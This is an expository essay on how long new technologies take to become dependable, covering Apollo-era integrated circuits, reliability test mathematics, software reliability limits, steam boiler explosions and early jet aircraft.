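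A manufacturer's parts could also become less reliable. MIT plotted the failures in successive lots from one approved supplier, each of 2,000 to 5,000 gates. Once the supplier had learned the process, usually no more than 0.15% of a lot failed badly after stress. The failure rate jumped in late April 1964, possibly because the company was moving staff off the line before a shutdown. MIT bought none of these gates between June and October that year, and the line stopped. When production resumed, several lots had more failures and more kinds of failure than before. MIT accepted some of these lots under a waiver because it was not yet sure of its acceptance limits, and gates from several of them later failed in use. The gate's design and the general method of making it had not changed, so the supplier's earlier record would have misled anyone who relied on it alone.

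Suppliers drew similar lessons. Speer interviewed two of them after the first Moon landing for *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws* (1969). Bert Stelzer of Motorola said that reliability required constant production, because a manufacturer can't monitor a process that keeps starting and stopping. He also said that Apollo had needed no major process innovation, and that burn-in removed only 1 to 2% of Motorola's parts, many of them just outside a specification. Gordon Russell of Fairchild said that his company needed separate production lines for Apollo parts. He disliked letting the customer do the screening, because Fairchild then lost a good way to monitor its process. When too many parts in a lot failed, Fairchild got the whole lot back and could not resubmit any of it. Speer reports no failures in the Apollo computer up to that time, but his account relies on companies that were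 glad to publicize this.

By 1965, seven years after Kilby's first circuit and about four after the first sales, integrated circuits met only part of the definition of dependable. One of MIT's three manufacturers had a known failure rate that met a demanding requirement, but the other two could not match it, so ordinary producers could not yet reproduce the result. In 1967 NASA was still trying to turn the practices behind this result into a general standard. *High Reliability Screening of Semiconductor and Integrated Circuit Devices* (Lombardi, McDonough and Padden, 1967) proposed a specification that would require makers to document every production step and get written consent before changing anything that might affect performance. Makers would lose their approved status if their poor process control caused more than one failure per 5 million hours of operation. That limit is 200 failures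 per billion hours, about 11 times the rate that MIT had already shown to be achievable. The late 1960s are therefore a reasonable date for dependable integrated circuits from a range of approved suppliers.

### Yield and chip area

A manufacturer also had to make enough working circuits to sell them at a tolerable price. Suppose that a wafer has D fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, and that a chip has area A. The expected number of defects on the chip is DA, and the chance that it has none is

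Y = e^(−DA)

where Y is the yield. This has the same form as the formula for surviving a constant failure rate, with area in place of time.

At 10 fatal defects per square centimetre, a chip 1 millimetre square has an area of 0.01 square centimetres, so DA = 0.1 and the yield is about 90%. A chip 5 millimetres square has 25 times the area, so DA = 2.5 and the yield is 8%. If the manufacturer cuts the defects to 2 per square centimetre, the small chip's yield rises to 98% and the large chip's rises to 61%. Cleaner processing therefore matters most to manufacturers who want to put more components on a chip.

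The formula underestimates yield when defects cluster. If half of a wafer has no defects and the other half has 20 per square centimetre, the average is still 10, but the yield of large chips is now about 50%, since nearly all the chips in the clean half work. Jungbluth and Wang, also in Goldberg and Vaccaro's volume, found an extreme case of clustering when they used X-rays to map crystal flaws in a silicon wafer. In two areas almost free of flaws, 75% and 56% of the transistor junctions withstood the required voltage, while none did in an area dense with flaws.

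Process control can improve yield and reliability together because the same kind of flaw may cause an immediate failure or a delayed one. Berger and his colleagues at Philco studied the thin aluminium strips that connect the parts of a circuit. Where a strip climbs over a step in the oxide, it may be narrower, which raises its resistance and makes it heat up. The heat speeds up chemical changes that eventually break the connection. A strip that is broken at the step fails the factory test and lowers the yield, while one that is only narrowed there passes and may fail in service. A manufacturer that learns to deposit the metal evenly will have fewer failures of both kinds.

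MIT's comparison of manufacturers fits this explanation, since the company with the fewest failures under stress also had no failures in use. But a high yield alone does not mean the circuits will last, because a fault such as slow corrosion may have almost no effect on how many chips pass their first test.

### Who carried the early cost

Military and space programmes bought practically all the integrated circuits sold in 1963 and over 95% of those made in 1964. Their orders gave manufacturers large production runs before most private customers were ready to buy. Prices were already falling, and they were lower for large orders. In 1964 an integrated circuit cost about $4 per transistor in small quantities, but $1.50 to $1.75 in orders of more than 50,000. In similar quantities, military contractors paid between 75 cents and $2 for an individual transistor, which they still had to wire to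 other parts. Figures from Slomovic show that the government's share of purchases in the wider semiconductor market, which includes separate transistors and diodes, fell over the 1960s, though not in every year.

| Year | All US semiconductor shipments | Shipments to the government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $542 million | $258 million | 48% |
| 1962 | $575 million | $223 million | 39% |
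| 1964 | $676 million | $192 million | 28% |
| 1966 | $1,123 million | $298 million | 27% |
| 1968 | $1,159 million | $294 million | 25% |
| 1971 | $1,519 million | $193 million | 13% |

The government spent slightly more in 1968 than in 1960, but its share of purchases halved because other customers' purchases tripled, from $284 million to $865 million.

In his foreword to the Air Force Systems Command account, General Bernard Schriever, the head of the command, attributed the birth and explosive growth of integrated circuits directly to the Defense Department's policy, his own command's management and industry's response. His command had an interest in that conclusion, and it is wrong about the birth. According to Slomovic, Kilby worked without government funding, although he knew that the government was interested. The armed forces were backing other ideas at the time. The Army spent $26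 million on its modules between 1957 and 1963, while the Air Force hoped to make blocks of solid material that would do a circuit's job without containing recognisable components. Integrated circuits did not fit any of these programmes, although the Air Force later gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop them.

The claim about growth is more plausible. IBM's refusal suggests that, without Apollo and Minuteman, manufacturers would have found few large buyers in 1962. They would have made fewer circuits, and so found and corrected faults more slowly. Government buyers also asked for evidence that a circuit would fail only a few times in a billion hours, and paid for the tests and failure analysis that produced it. Most private customers did not need such evidence.

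Commercial firms, however, had strong reasons to adopt integrated circuits eventually. By 1964 every large computer maker was exploring them, and many in the industry expected commercial machines that used them by the end of 1965, only about three years after NASA's announcement. If those firms would have acted at the same time without government purchases, the purchases brought the technology forward by about three years.

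But the commercial plans of 1964 depended partly on prices and production experience that military orders had already made possible. Without those orders, the circuits would have been more expensive and had a shorter track record, and computer makers might have waited longer to use them, though nobody can know how much longer. Because private demand for semiconductors was growing so fast, the evidence better supports a delay of some years than the view that private industry would never have developed the circuits. The case for government influence is stronger for reliability than for price, because commercial computers could be repaired, unlike those on spacecraft.

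### The MOS transistor's separate lag

The logic gates in the Apollo computer used junction transistors. Another kind, the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, was first shown to work about 1960. It has a metal electrode, called the gate, above a thin layer of oxide on the silicon. In one common version, a positive voltage on the gate attracts electrons to the surface of the silicon, where they form a channel that can carry current. Without that voltage, the channel disappears and the transistor is off.

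MOS transistors are simple and small, so they suited chips with many components. But early ones were unstable, particularly when warm and under voltage, and sodium turned out to be the main cause. A sodium ion has a positive charge and can move through the oxide. When the gate is positive, it pushes the ions towards the silicon, where they attract electrons just as the gate does. The transistor may then switch at the wrong voltage, or stay on when it should be off.

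Very little sodium is enough. Charge that collects next to the silicon shifts the switching voltage by

ΔV = qN/C

where q is the charge on one ion, N is the number of ions per square centimetre and C is the capacitance of the oxide over the same area. For an oxide a tenth of a micrometre thick, a trillion ions per square centimetre shift the voltage by nearly 5 volts. That is about one ion for every 700 silicon atoms at the surface. A junction transistor carries its current deeper in the crystal and is less sensitive to the same contamination, which helps explain why a process good enough for Apollo's gates was not good enough for MOS.

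Researchers found a remedy for the instability before they agreed on its cause. In 1964 they showed that diffusing phosphorus into the oxide suppressed the instability at temperatures up to 175°C, but they attributed it to something other than moving sodium. At the 1965 symposium, Carlson, Brown, Fuller and Osborne of Texas Instruments noted that nobody had yet published direct measurements of sodium in these oxide layers. Ordinary chemical methods were not sensitive enough to detect it.

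They therefore put oxidised silicon slices in a nuclear reactor for 24 hours, which made some of the sodium radioactive. They had to work quickly because half of the radioactive sodium decays every 15 hours. They dissolved the oxide one thin layer at a time and measured the radioactivity in each to find how much sodium lay at each depth. One likely source of the sodium was the furnace. The quartz tubes in which they heated the silicon contained 10 parts of sodium per million, and the furnace liners around the tubes contained up to 5%. In a related experiment, S. S. Choi put radioactive sodium on a glass base of the kind used in thin-film circuits and photographed its radiation. The pictures showed that the sodium moved away from a positively charged strip.

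This knowledge let manufacturers control a fault that had previously appeared as unexplained drift. They needed cleaner furnaces as well as phosphorus, so even a company that already made other integrated circuits well still had work to do on MOS. By about 1970 manufacturers were using MOS transistors in memory chips. In 1971, about 11 years after the first MOS transistor, Intel produced the first microprocessor, which also used MOS transistors and put the central parts of a computer on one chip. The initial demand came from makers of electronic calculators, and this time the armed forces were neither the sponsor nor the intended first customer.

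## Why high reliability takes time to reach and to prove

Before anyone can depend on a new device, engineers have to remove most of its faults and then show that few remain. The second step can take longer than the first. The gates from MIT's best Apollo supplier may have been as reliable in 1964 as they were in August 1965, but in 1964 they had not yet run long enough for engineers to show it.

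### How long a test has to run

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a part fails less often than some limit λ. It runs a batch for a total of t device-hours (the number of parts times the hours each one runs), and nothing fails. If the true failure rate were exactly λ, the chance of such a clean run would be e^(−λt). When that chance is 10%, engineers have 90% confidence that the rate is below λ, because parts at the limit would produce a failure nine times out of ten. For confidence C, the test has to be long enough that

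e^(−λt) = 1 − C, which gives t = −ln(1 − C)/λ

To show with 90% confidence that a part fails at a rate of at most 0.001% per 1,000 hours, or 10 failures per billion hours, a manufacturer needs 230 million device-hours of testing without a failure. This is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, divided by the failure rate. Bell Labs estimated that rate for its 2N559 transistor. The manufacturer could run the test on 10,000 parts for 2.6 years. By the same formula, MIT's limit of 18 failures per billion hours for its best supplier implies about 128 million gate-hours without a failure.

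Raising confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the length of the test, whereas each further nine of reliability makes it ten times as long. A single failure during the test raises the test time needed for 90% confidence from 230 million device-hours to about 390 million. The formula also works for distance, and Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that a driverless car would need 275 million test miles to show a low enough death rate.

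All this assumes a constant failure rate. Without one, a manufacturer can't learn as much from running 10,000 parts for 2.6 years as from running 1,000 parts for 26 years, because a short test misses slow faults such as corrosion, no matter how many parts are running.

### Using heat to shorten the test

Many semiconductor faults develop through chemical reactions or the slow movement of atoms, and both go faster when the part is hot. An atom needs a certain energy, the activation energy, before it can react or move, and at higher temperatures more atoms have it. Stanley (1972), in *Procurement of Reliable Semiconductor Devices for Military Space Applications*, gives the usual formula for the speed of such a process, known as the Arrhenius relation:

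rate = A e^(−E/kT)

where E is the activation energy, T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin) and A is a constant for the process. Dividing the rate at a high temperature T₂ by the rate at a normal temperature T₁ removes A:

speed-up = e^[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Suppose a part normally runs at 55 °C (328 kelvin) and the manufacturer tests it at 150 °C (423 kelvin). With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV), the exponent is 5.56 and the part ages about 260 times as fast, so an hour in the oven equals about 11 days of normal use. The test of 230 million device-hours then takes only about 890,000, which 1,000 parts can complete in 37 days.

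The speed-up depends heavily on the activation energy, which differs from fault to fault. The energies below come from Stanley's review.

| Fault | Activation energy | Speed-up from 55 to 150 °C | Normal use represented by 890,000 hot hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voids where a gold wire meets aluminium | 0.2 eV | 5 | 4 million hours |
| Growth of gold-aluminium compounds | 0.7 eV | 260 | 230 million hours |
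| Failures at transistor junctions | 1.1 eV | 6,200 | 5.5 billion hours |

If engineers assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV but the part's worst fault has one of 0.2 eV, a test with no failures shows only that this fault causes fewer than about 530 failures per billion hours, instead of fewer than 10. This was a practical danger because joints between gold and aluminium had already failed in Minuteman's circuits, and the researchers Stanley cites put the activation energy for voids in such joints anywhere from 0.2 eV to about 1 eV.

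The Philco engineers' warning about overstressing parts applies to heat too. Gold and silicon form an alloy that melts at 370 °C, so Stanley treats that temperature as the practical limit for this kind of test. Other faults hardly respond to steady heat. For example, a loose metal particle inside the package may cause a short circuit only when the equipment shakes. One study in Stanley's review found that intermittent heating produced damaging voids in gold-aluminium joints more effectively than continuous heating at a higher temperature. A steady oven test may therefore overstate the reliability of equipment that people switch on and off.

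Records from normal conditions provide a check on high-temperature tests. *Monolithic Bipolar SSI/MSI Digital & Linear Integrated Circuit Analysis* (Malik, 1978), a report for the US Army on circuits in stored missiles, combined about 20 billion device-hours of storage with 247 million hours of high-temperature tests. Its model predicts storage failure rates from 0.875 per billion device-hours for the highest military grade to 1,178 for commercial circuits that joined gold wires to aluminium. Confirming the lowest rate directly, at 90% confidence, would require storing 300,000 parts for a year without a failure.

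### Removing faults: Duane's rule

A test can show that a product is not good enough, but the product improves only when engineers find out why it failed and change it. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate reliability growth. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported that several quite different electromechanical and mechanical systems had improved at remarkably similar rates during development. As NIST describes it, he plotted the average time between failures so far against total operating time, both on logarithmic scales, and the points tended to follow a straight line. In symbols,

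M = M₁(t/t₁)^α

where M is the total operating time t divided by the number of failures up to then, M₁ is the value of M at some earlier time t₁, and α is the slope of the line. Because M includes all the early failures, it understates how good the product has become. ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* gives the current time between failures as M/(1 − α), which is twice M when α is 0.5.

At α = 0.5, the time between failures rises with the square root of operating time, so a tenfold gain, or one more nine, takes 100 times as much operation. The same gain takes about 46 times as much operation at α = 0.6 and about 2,200 times as much at α = 0.3.

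With a fixed number of units in service, reaching several nines is nearly hopeless. But a successful product usually spreads, so operating time accumulates faster every year. The table shows how many more years it takes to reach each nine for a product that has completed one year of operation, with α = 0.5.

| Further nines | Total operation needed | Constant use | Total doubles every year | Total rises tenfold every year |
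|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times the original | 99 years | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 9,999 years | 13.3 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 1,000,000 times | 999,999 years | 19.9 years | 6 years |

If use grows exponentially, each nine takes the same number of years. That resembles Karpathy's impression of self-driving, except that he thought each nine took the same amount of work, while under Duane's rule the work increases. The number of failures to date is t/M, which at α = 0.5 rises tenfold with every nine. If engineers have investigated 10 failures, they must investigate about 90 more to gain the next nine and 900 more for the one after. A company whose product is spreading quickly gets the failures it needs to learn from, but it also needs enough engineers to keep up with them.

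Duane's rule is an observed pattern, and according to ReliaWiki, no underlying theory predicts α before the data come in. Dwyer adds that the rule describes an ideal case in which engineers correct each failure on the test units as they discover it, which is not typical of equipment in the field. If nobody fixes the faults, more operation produces more failures without improving reliability.

### Why software is different

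A transistor can work for years and then break because something in it has changed. Software does not wear out in this way. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that a program's faults are there from the start, and that the program gives a right or wrong answer to each input. Its failures still look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If a program receives K inputs an hour and each has a small probability p of triggering a fault, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is approximately

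1 − e^(−Kpt)

This is the constant-failure-rate model again, with λ = Kp. The formula for test time therefore applies to software too, but many of the usual engineering remedies do not. An identical spare computer running the same program will fail on the same input. Extra strength doesn't help either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a mechanical part designed for twice the expected load will probably survive the normal load, whereas software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events. For the same reason, no single stress brings out hidden software faults sooner, as heating in an oven does for hardware faults.

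Complicated designs in general have these problems. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that building the same functions in hardware would help, because a circuit of similar complexity would be as likely to contain design mistakes. Ordinary hardware reliability calculations cover physical failures but not design mistakes.

Software does become more reliable during testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, a reliability growth model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Testers ran the program nearly 12 times as long to make it 3.6 times as reliable, which corresponds to an α of about 0.53, close to the value used above.

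Littlewood and Strigini attribute the diminishing returns to the fact that some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testers find and remove the frequent ones first, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. If a program contains 1,000 such faults, together they make it fail about once every five years, but fixing any one of them prevents only a thousandth of those failures. Each fix may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini report that reliability eventually levelled off in some large systems because a fix was as likely to do harm as good.

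### The limits of testing software

Airliners need far more reliable software than this. The usual requirement for a critical system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, the risk adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a system which just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

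Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test of this kind would take. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a 10-hour flight, which is stricter still. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so a test of one copy would take 1.1 million years to reach the first expected failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because the systems are so expensive.

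Extrapolating from reliability growth doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as researchers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the airliner requirement after they removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

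Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after watching a program run perfectly. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the probability that the program survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must either watch the program run that long without failure first or start with good reasons to trust it. A good record for the development method is one such reason, but a weak one. If a method's first ten products all met the requirement, then by similar reasoning, the eleventh has a 92% chance of doing so.

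Faster computers have since made some of these tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation cheaply. The doubt is then whether the simulated inputs resemble real ones and whether the checking program recognises every wrong answer. They also reject the fixed limits on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them, since the limit depends on the system and the budget.

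### Ways round the limits

One response is to add redundancy by having three teams write the software separately and using the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

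A short test also cannot establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year-long test would most likely show no joint failures, and engineers who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the whole system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Redundancy still helps, but Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, interprets the experiments as supporting at most a 100-fold gain in reliability.

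A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test does. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need such proofs, and that designers must keep the systems simple enough for the proofs to be feasible. But a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and the program can still be dangerous if the specification leaves out something about the real world. Proofs can also contain errors, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

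Operators can also limit how much a new system runs at first, then expand its use as safe operation builds up evidence, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows why the early period matters. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but certification was badly wrong about the other 10%, which crash once in 100 flights. A passenger who knows only that a model is new and certified faces a crash risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one.

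With these numbers, 1,000 safe flights would reduce the risk to less than two in 10 million, since a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. If bad models crashed only once in 10,000 flights, the same 1,000 flights would reduce the risk by only about a tenth. A cautious start therefore exposes gross errors faster than subtle ones. The result also depends on the starting beliefs, so researchers look for safe assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case chance of future failure-free operation across a set of possible starting beliefs.

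Critical systems in service have been more reliable than tests alone would suggest. Bishop supposes that tests can show a failure rate no better than one per 10,000 hours, and that each airliner has 100 critical systems. If those systems failed that often, and every failure were fatal, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. They actually had around 40 accidents a year from all causes.

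Bishop offers two reasons why software might do so much better in service. Pilots and backup systems prevent most failures from becoming accidents, and engineers can remove a fault from every aircraft once they understand it. If each failure gives them a probability p_fix of removing the fault, the fault will cause 1/p_fix failures on average before it disappears. With N dangerous faults, and a probability p_acc that a failure leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

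N × p_acc/p_fix

In his example, the software has one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected number of accidents across the fleet is 0.01 if the aircraft stay on the ground during each attempted repair, and about 0.02 if they keep flying for the three months a repair takes. Averaged over five years of sales, the second case gives about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 if nobody fixed anything.

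This is a strong argument for recording and investigating every failure, but a weaker one for trusting a new system on its first day. Bishop's inputs are estimates. The result is proportional to the number of dangerous faults, which nobody knows in advance, and it assumes that repairs introduce no new ones. He also acknowledges that early users may face a higher risk than the average.

Designers can instead rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which a safety assessment could never assume that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more safety than that must get it from separate protective equipment.

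### What sets the length of the lag

If n units run continuously and testing speeds up their faults by a factor a, the calendar time for a clean test is

−ln(1 − C)/(λna)

More use or faster accelerated testing can offset the extra time needed to prove a lower failure rate. For example, a requirement ten times as strict takes no longer to prove if ten times as many units are running.

The speed of diagnosis matters because a repair changes the product under test. Suppose a part needs 2.6 years of testing without a failure, but one fails after a year and engineers take six months to find and fix the cause. If the test then starts again, the proof takes at least 4.1 years. Engineers can sometimes keep part of the earlier record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using evidence from before a change,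 some of which assume that the change was an improvement. The earlier record is weaker evidence if the repair might have made the product less reliable.

Differences in how much a product is used and how reliable it must be can affect the time needed to prove its reliability more than anything else. Suppose a consumer product is allowed one failure per 100,000 hours and a million units are in constant use. Its maker could demonstrate this rate at 90% confidence after 14 minutes without a failure, provided every failure was noticed. For an aircraft system allowed one failure per billion hours, 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need about 7,700 years without a failure to reach the same confidence.

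## Steam boilers, jet engines, penicillin and electric factories

Testing and repair took up only part of the time older technologies needed to become dependable. People used steam boilers for decades without knowing why they exploded. After penicillin was discovered, almost twelve years passed before anyone tried it on an infected animal. The first jet engines wore out within hours because of the metals in them. Electric motors worked well long before they made factories much more productive.

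### Steam boilers

A high-pressure steam engine gives more power for its size than the low-pressure engines James Watt built in the eighteenth century. Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engines first appeared in Britain around 1801, according to History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology*. The boiler is dangerous because water under pressure stays liquid well above 100 °C. If the shell tears open, some of the water turns to steam at once and expands violently.

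A boiler at Greenwich exploded in September 1803. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills, who attributes the explosion to a labourer stopping the engine without releasing the safety valve while the boy who had learned to run it was away catching eels.

High-pressure engines spread fastest on the rivers of the American West, where fuel was plentiful but capital and skill were scarce. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

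Engineers had several theories about why boilers exploded, most of them wrong. Some believed water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which exploded. Others thought cold water pumped into a hot boiler turned instantly into steam at enormous pressure. In 1830, after an explosion killed perhaps 60 people on the steamboat *Helen McGregor*, the US Treasury agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, an applied science society in Philadelphia. The institute had asked for about $1,500.

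The experimenters built a small glass boiler, so that they could see inside, and a larger iron one. They showed that the water did not split into explosive gases. Pumping water into hot steam lowered the pressure, and more water lowered it further. They also burst boilers in a quarry and found that a slow rise in pressure could be as destructive as a sudden one. The real danger of low water was that the fire weakened the exposed metal.

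The institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on boiler metals in 1837, but few boiler operators read the results. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that the explosions report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from it. The basic knowledge therefore reached a wide readership about 13 years after the experimenters had it.

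Steamboats were nevertheless becoming safer. The figures below are averages of the yearly rates that Langlois and his colleagues calculated for the western rivers. They include only deaths from explosions, among both passengers and crew.

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1835–39 | 2.1 | 25 |
| 1845–49 | 0.9 | 8 |
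| 1855–59 | 0.2 | 3 |

The explosion rate fell about 22-fold in 30 years, a gain of a little more than one nine of reliability. Most people would not have noticed, because traffic grew so quickly. The same data imply that explosions rose from 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1850, although the rate per mile fell eightfold.

Duane's rule gives a rough estimate of how fast the industry was learning. The average distance traveled per explosion since 1825 rose from about 26 million person-miles at the end of 1829 to about 82 million at the end of 1851, while cumulative travel grew 41-fold. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.3, well below the 0.5 of the software tests described earlier. We would expect such slow learning if each explosion destroyed much of the evidence and the survivors blamed the wrong cause.

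Some of the improvement came from better equipment. The great majority of explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning to save time, so the water level fell. Shortly before 1852, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing while the boat was docked. Crews already knew that low water and explosions went together, so they did not need the correct theory to see the value of the pump.

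Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed about 150 people. The law required inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them. Inspectors' only pay for the job was a $5 fee from the boat's owner, and they could not tell by looking whether a boiler would hold. Langlois and his colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect on explosions.

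A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test every passenger boat's boilers each year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. A boiler that bursts when full of water does much less damage than one full of steam, because water barely compresses. The law also limited the working pressure, required a locked safety valve and let inspectors license engineers and order changes. Langlois and his colleagues extended the earlier trend and estimated that, without the law, explosions would have averaged 0.64 per 100 million person-miles in 1853–60. The actual average was 0.24.

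They may credit the law with some of the effect of the doctor pump and other new equipment, which came into use at nearly the same time. But the effect disappeared when they moved the assumed date of the change to 1848 or 1850, which supports the law's importance. They were replying to the historian John Burke, who had described an unregulated industry that failed until the government stepped in. The falling explosion rate counts against his claim that the unregulated industry failed. The contrast between the two laws supports his claim that government intervention worked, if intervention means a test that a bad boiler can fail.

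The steamboat laws did not cover factories, and by 1880 most exploding boilers were on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* printed the records of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which listed 170 explosions that year that killed 259 people and injured 555. Only 15 were on boats and other marine equipment, compared with 47 in woodworking mills. Unlike the inspectors of 1838, an insurer had a good reason to inspect boilers carefully, because it had to pay for explosions.

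*The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, records 159 boiler explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the next decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, and fewer earlier in the decade, so roughly one in 500, or somewhat more, exploded each year. A rate of one in 500 would be one explosion per 4.4 million boiler-hours if every boiler ran continuously. NASA's draft specification of 1967 would have allowed almost the same failure rate in an integrated circuit. A boiler needed to be far more reliable because one failure could kill dozens of people.

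Users also kept raising the pressure. A typical engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and at 80 in 1890, so boiler makers had to improve just to keep the risk from rising. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then adopted rules for boilers, and ASME wrote a national code. According to ASME, the first edition was dated 1914 and published in 1915. Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, but 49 states eventually wrote parts of the code into law.

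The code gave any competent manufacturer tested rules, which ordinary producers had lacked. For factory boilers, 1915 is therefore the earliest reasonable date for dependable use, about 114 years after Trevithick's engines. Passenger steamboats might qualify in the 1850s, about half a century after those engines. By 1855–59, their death rate per mile from explosions was about the same as the death rate per mile for American cars in 1987. But the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded in 1865, 13 years after the stricter law, and more than 1,500 people died.

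### Jet engines

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, first ran a jet engine on a test bench in April 1937. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives the aircraft forwards by expelling the hot gas backwards. The escaping gas also spins a turbine that powers the compressor. The turbine blades spin thousands of times a minute in gas hot enough to weaken ordinary steel. The force of the spinning gradually stretches the hot metal, a process engineers call creep, until it breaks.

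Britain and Germany both had jet fighters in service by the summer of 1944. The main German engine, the Jumo 004, typically lasted only 10 to 25 hours. Germany was short of nickel, cobalt and chromium, so its engineers used poorer steels and cooled the hottest parts with air. Britain's Welland engine, which used better alloys, ran for about 180 hours between overhauls. An air force could still use the German engine, because a fighter might not survive 25 hours of combat.

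Airlines needed engines that lasted for thousands of hours. Better alloys made this possible, and in May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet began the first jet passenger service. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing everyone on board, and Britain grounded the plane.

The fault was in the fuselage, not the engines. Jets are most efficient at high altitude, where passengers need a pressurised cabin. Pressurising the cabin on each flight stretches the fuselage slightly, and repeated stretching can make small cracks grow until the metal gives way, a process called fatigue. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. It burst after about 3,000 cycles, including its earlier flights. The two lost aircraft had made about 1,300 and 900 pressurised flights.

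De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the crashes, and its test section had survived more than ten times as many cycles as either lost aircraft. But the company had first put the same section under extra pressure to prove its strength. This overload stretched the metal at the weakest points and left it compressed, so cracks grew more slowly there than in the aircraft that airlines flew. The Philco engineers worried that overstressing a part would cause irrelevant failures, but overstressing De Havilland's test section hid a failure that occurred in service.

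A redesigned Comet began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, and the Boeing 707 followed three weeks later. The Soviet airline Aeroflot had been carrying passengers in jets since 1956. If the test is regular long-distance passenger service, jets took about 21 years from Whittle's bench run. Engineers spent the first seven years making engines good enough for war, and much of the rest making them last and finding an airframe fault that slower, lower-flying aircraft had been much less likely to reveal.

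Jet engines kept getting more reliable after 1958, and the reliability required of them rose too. Since 1953, a US rule had generally kept two-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case one engine stopped. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow some of them to fly up to 120 minutes away in 1985, and up to 180 minutes in 1988. For 180 minutes, the FAA looked for a fleet-wide rate of no more than about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 engine-hours.

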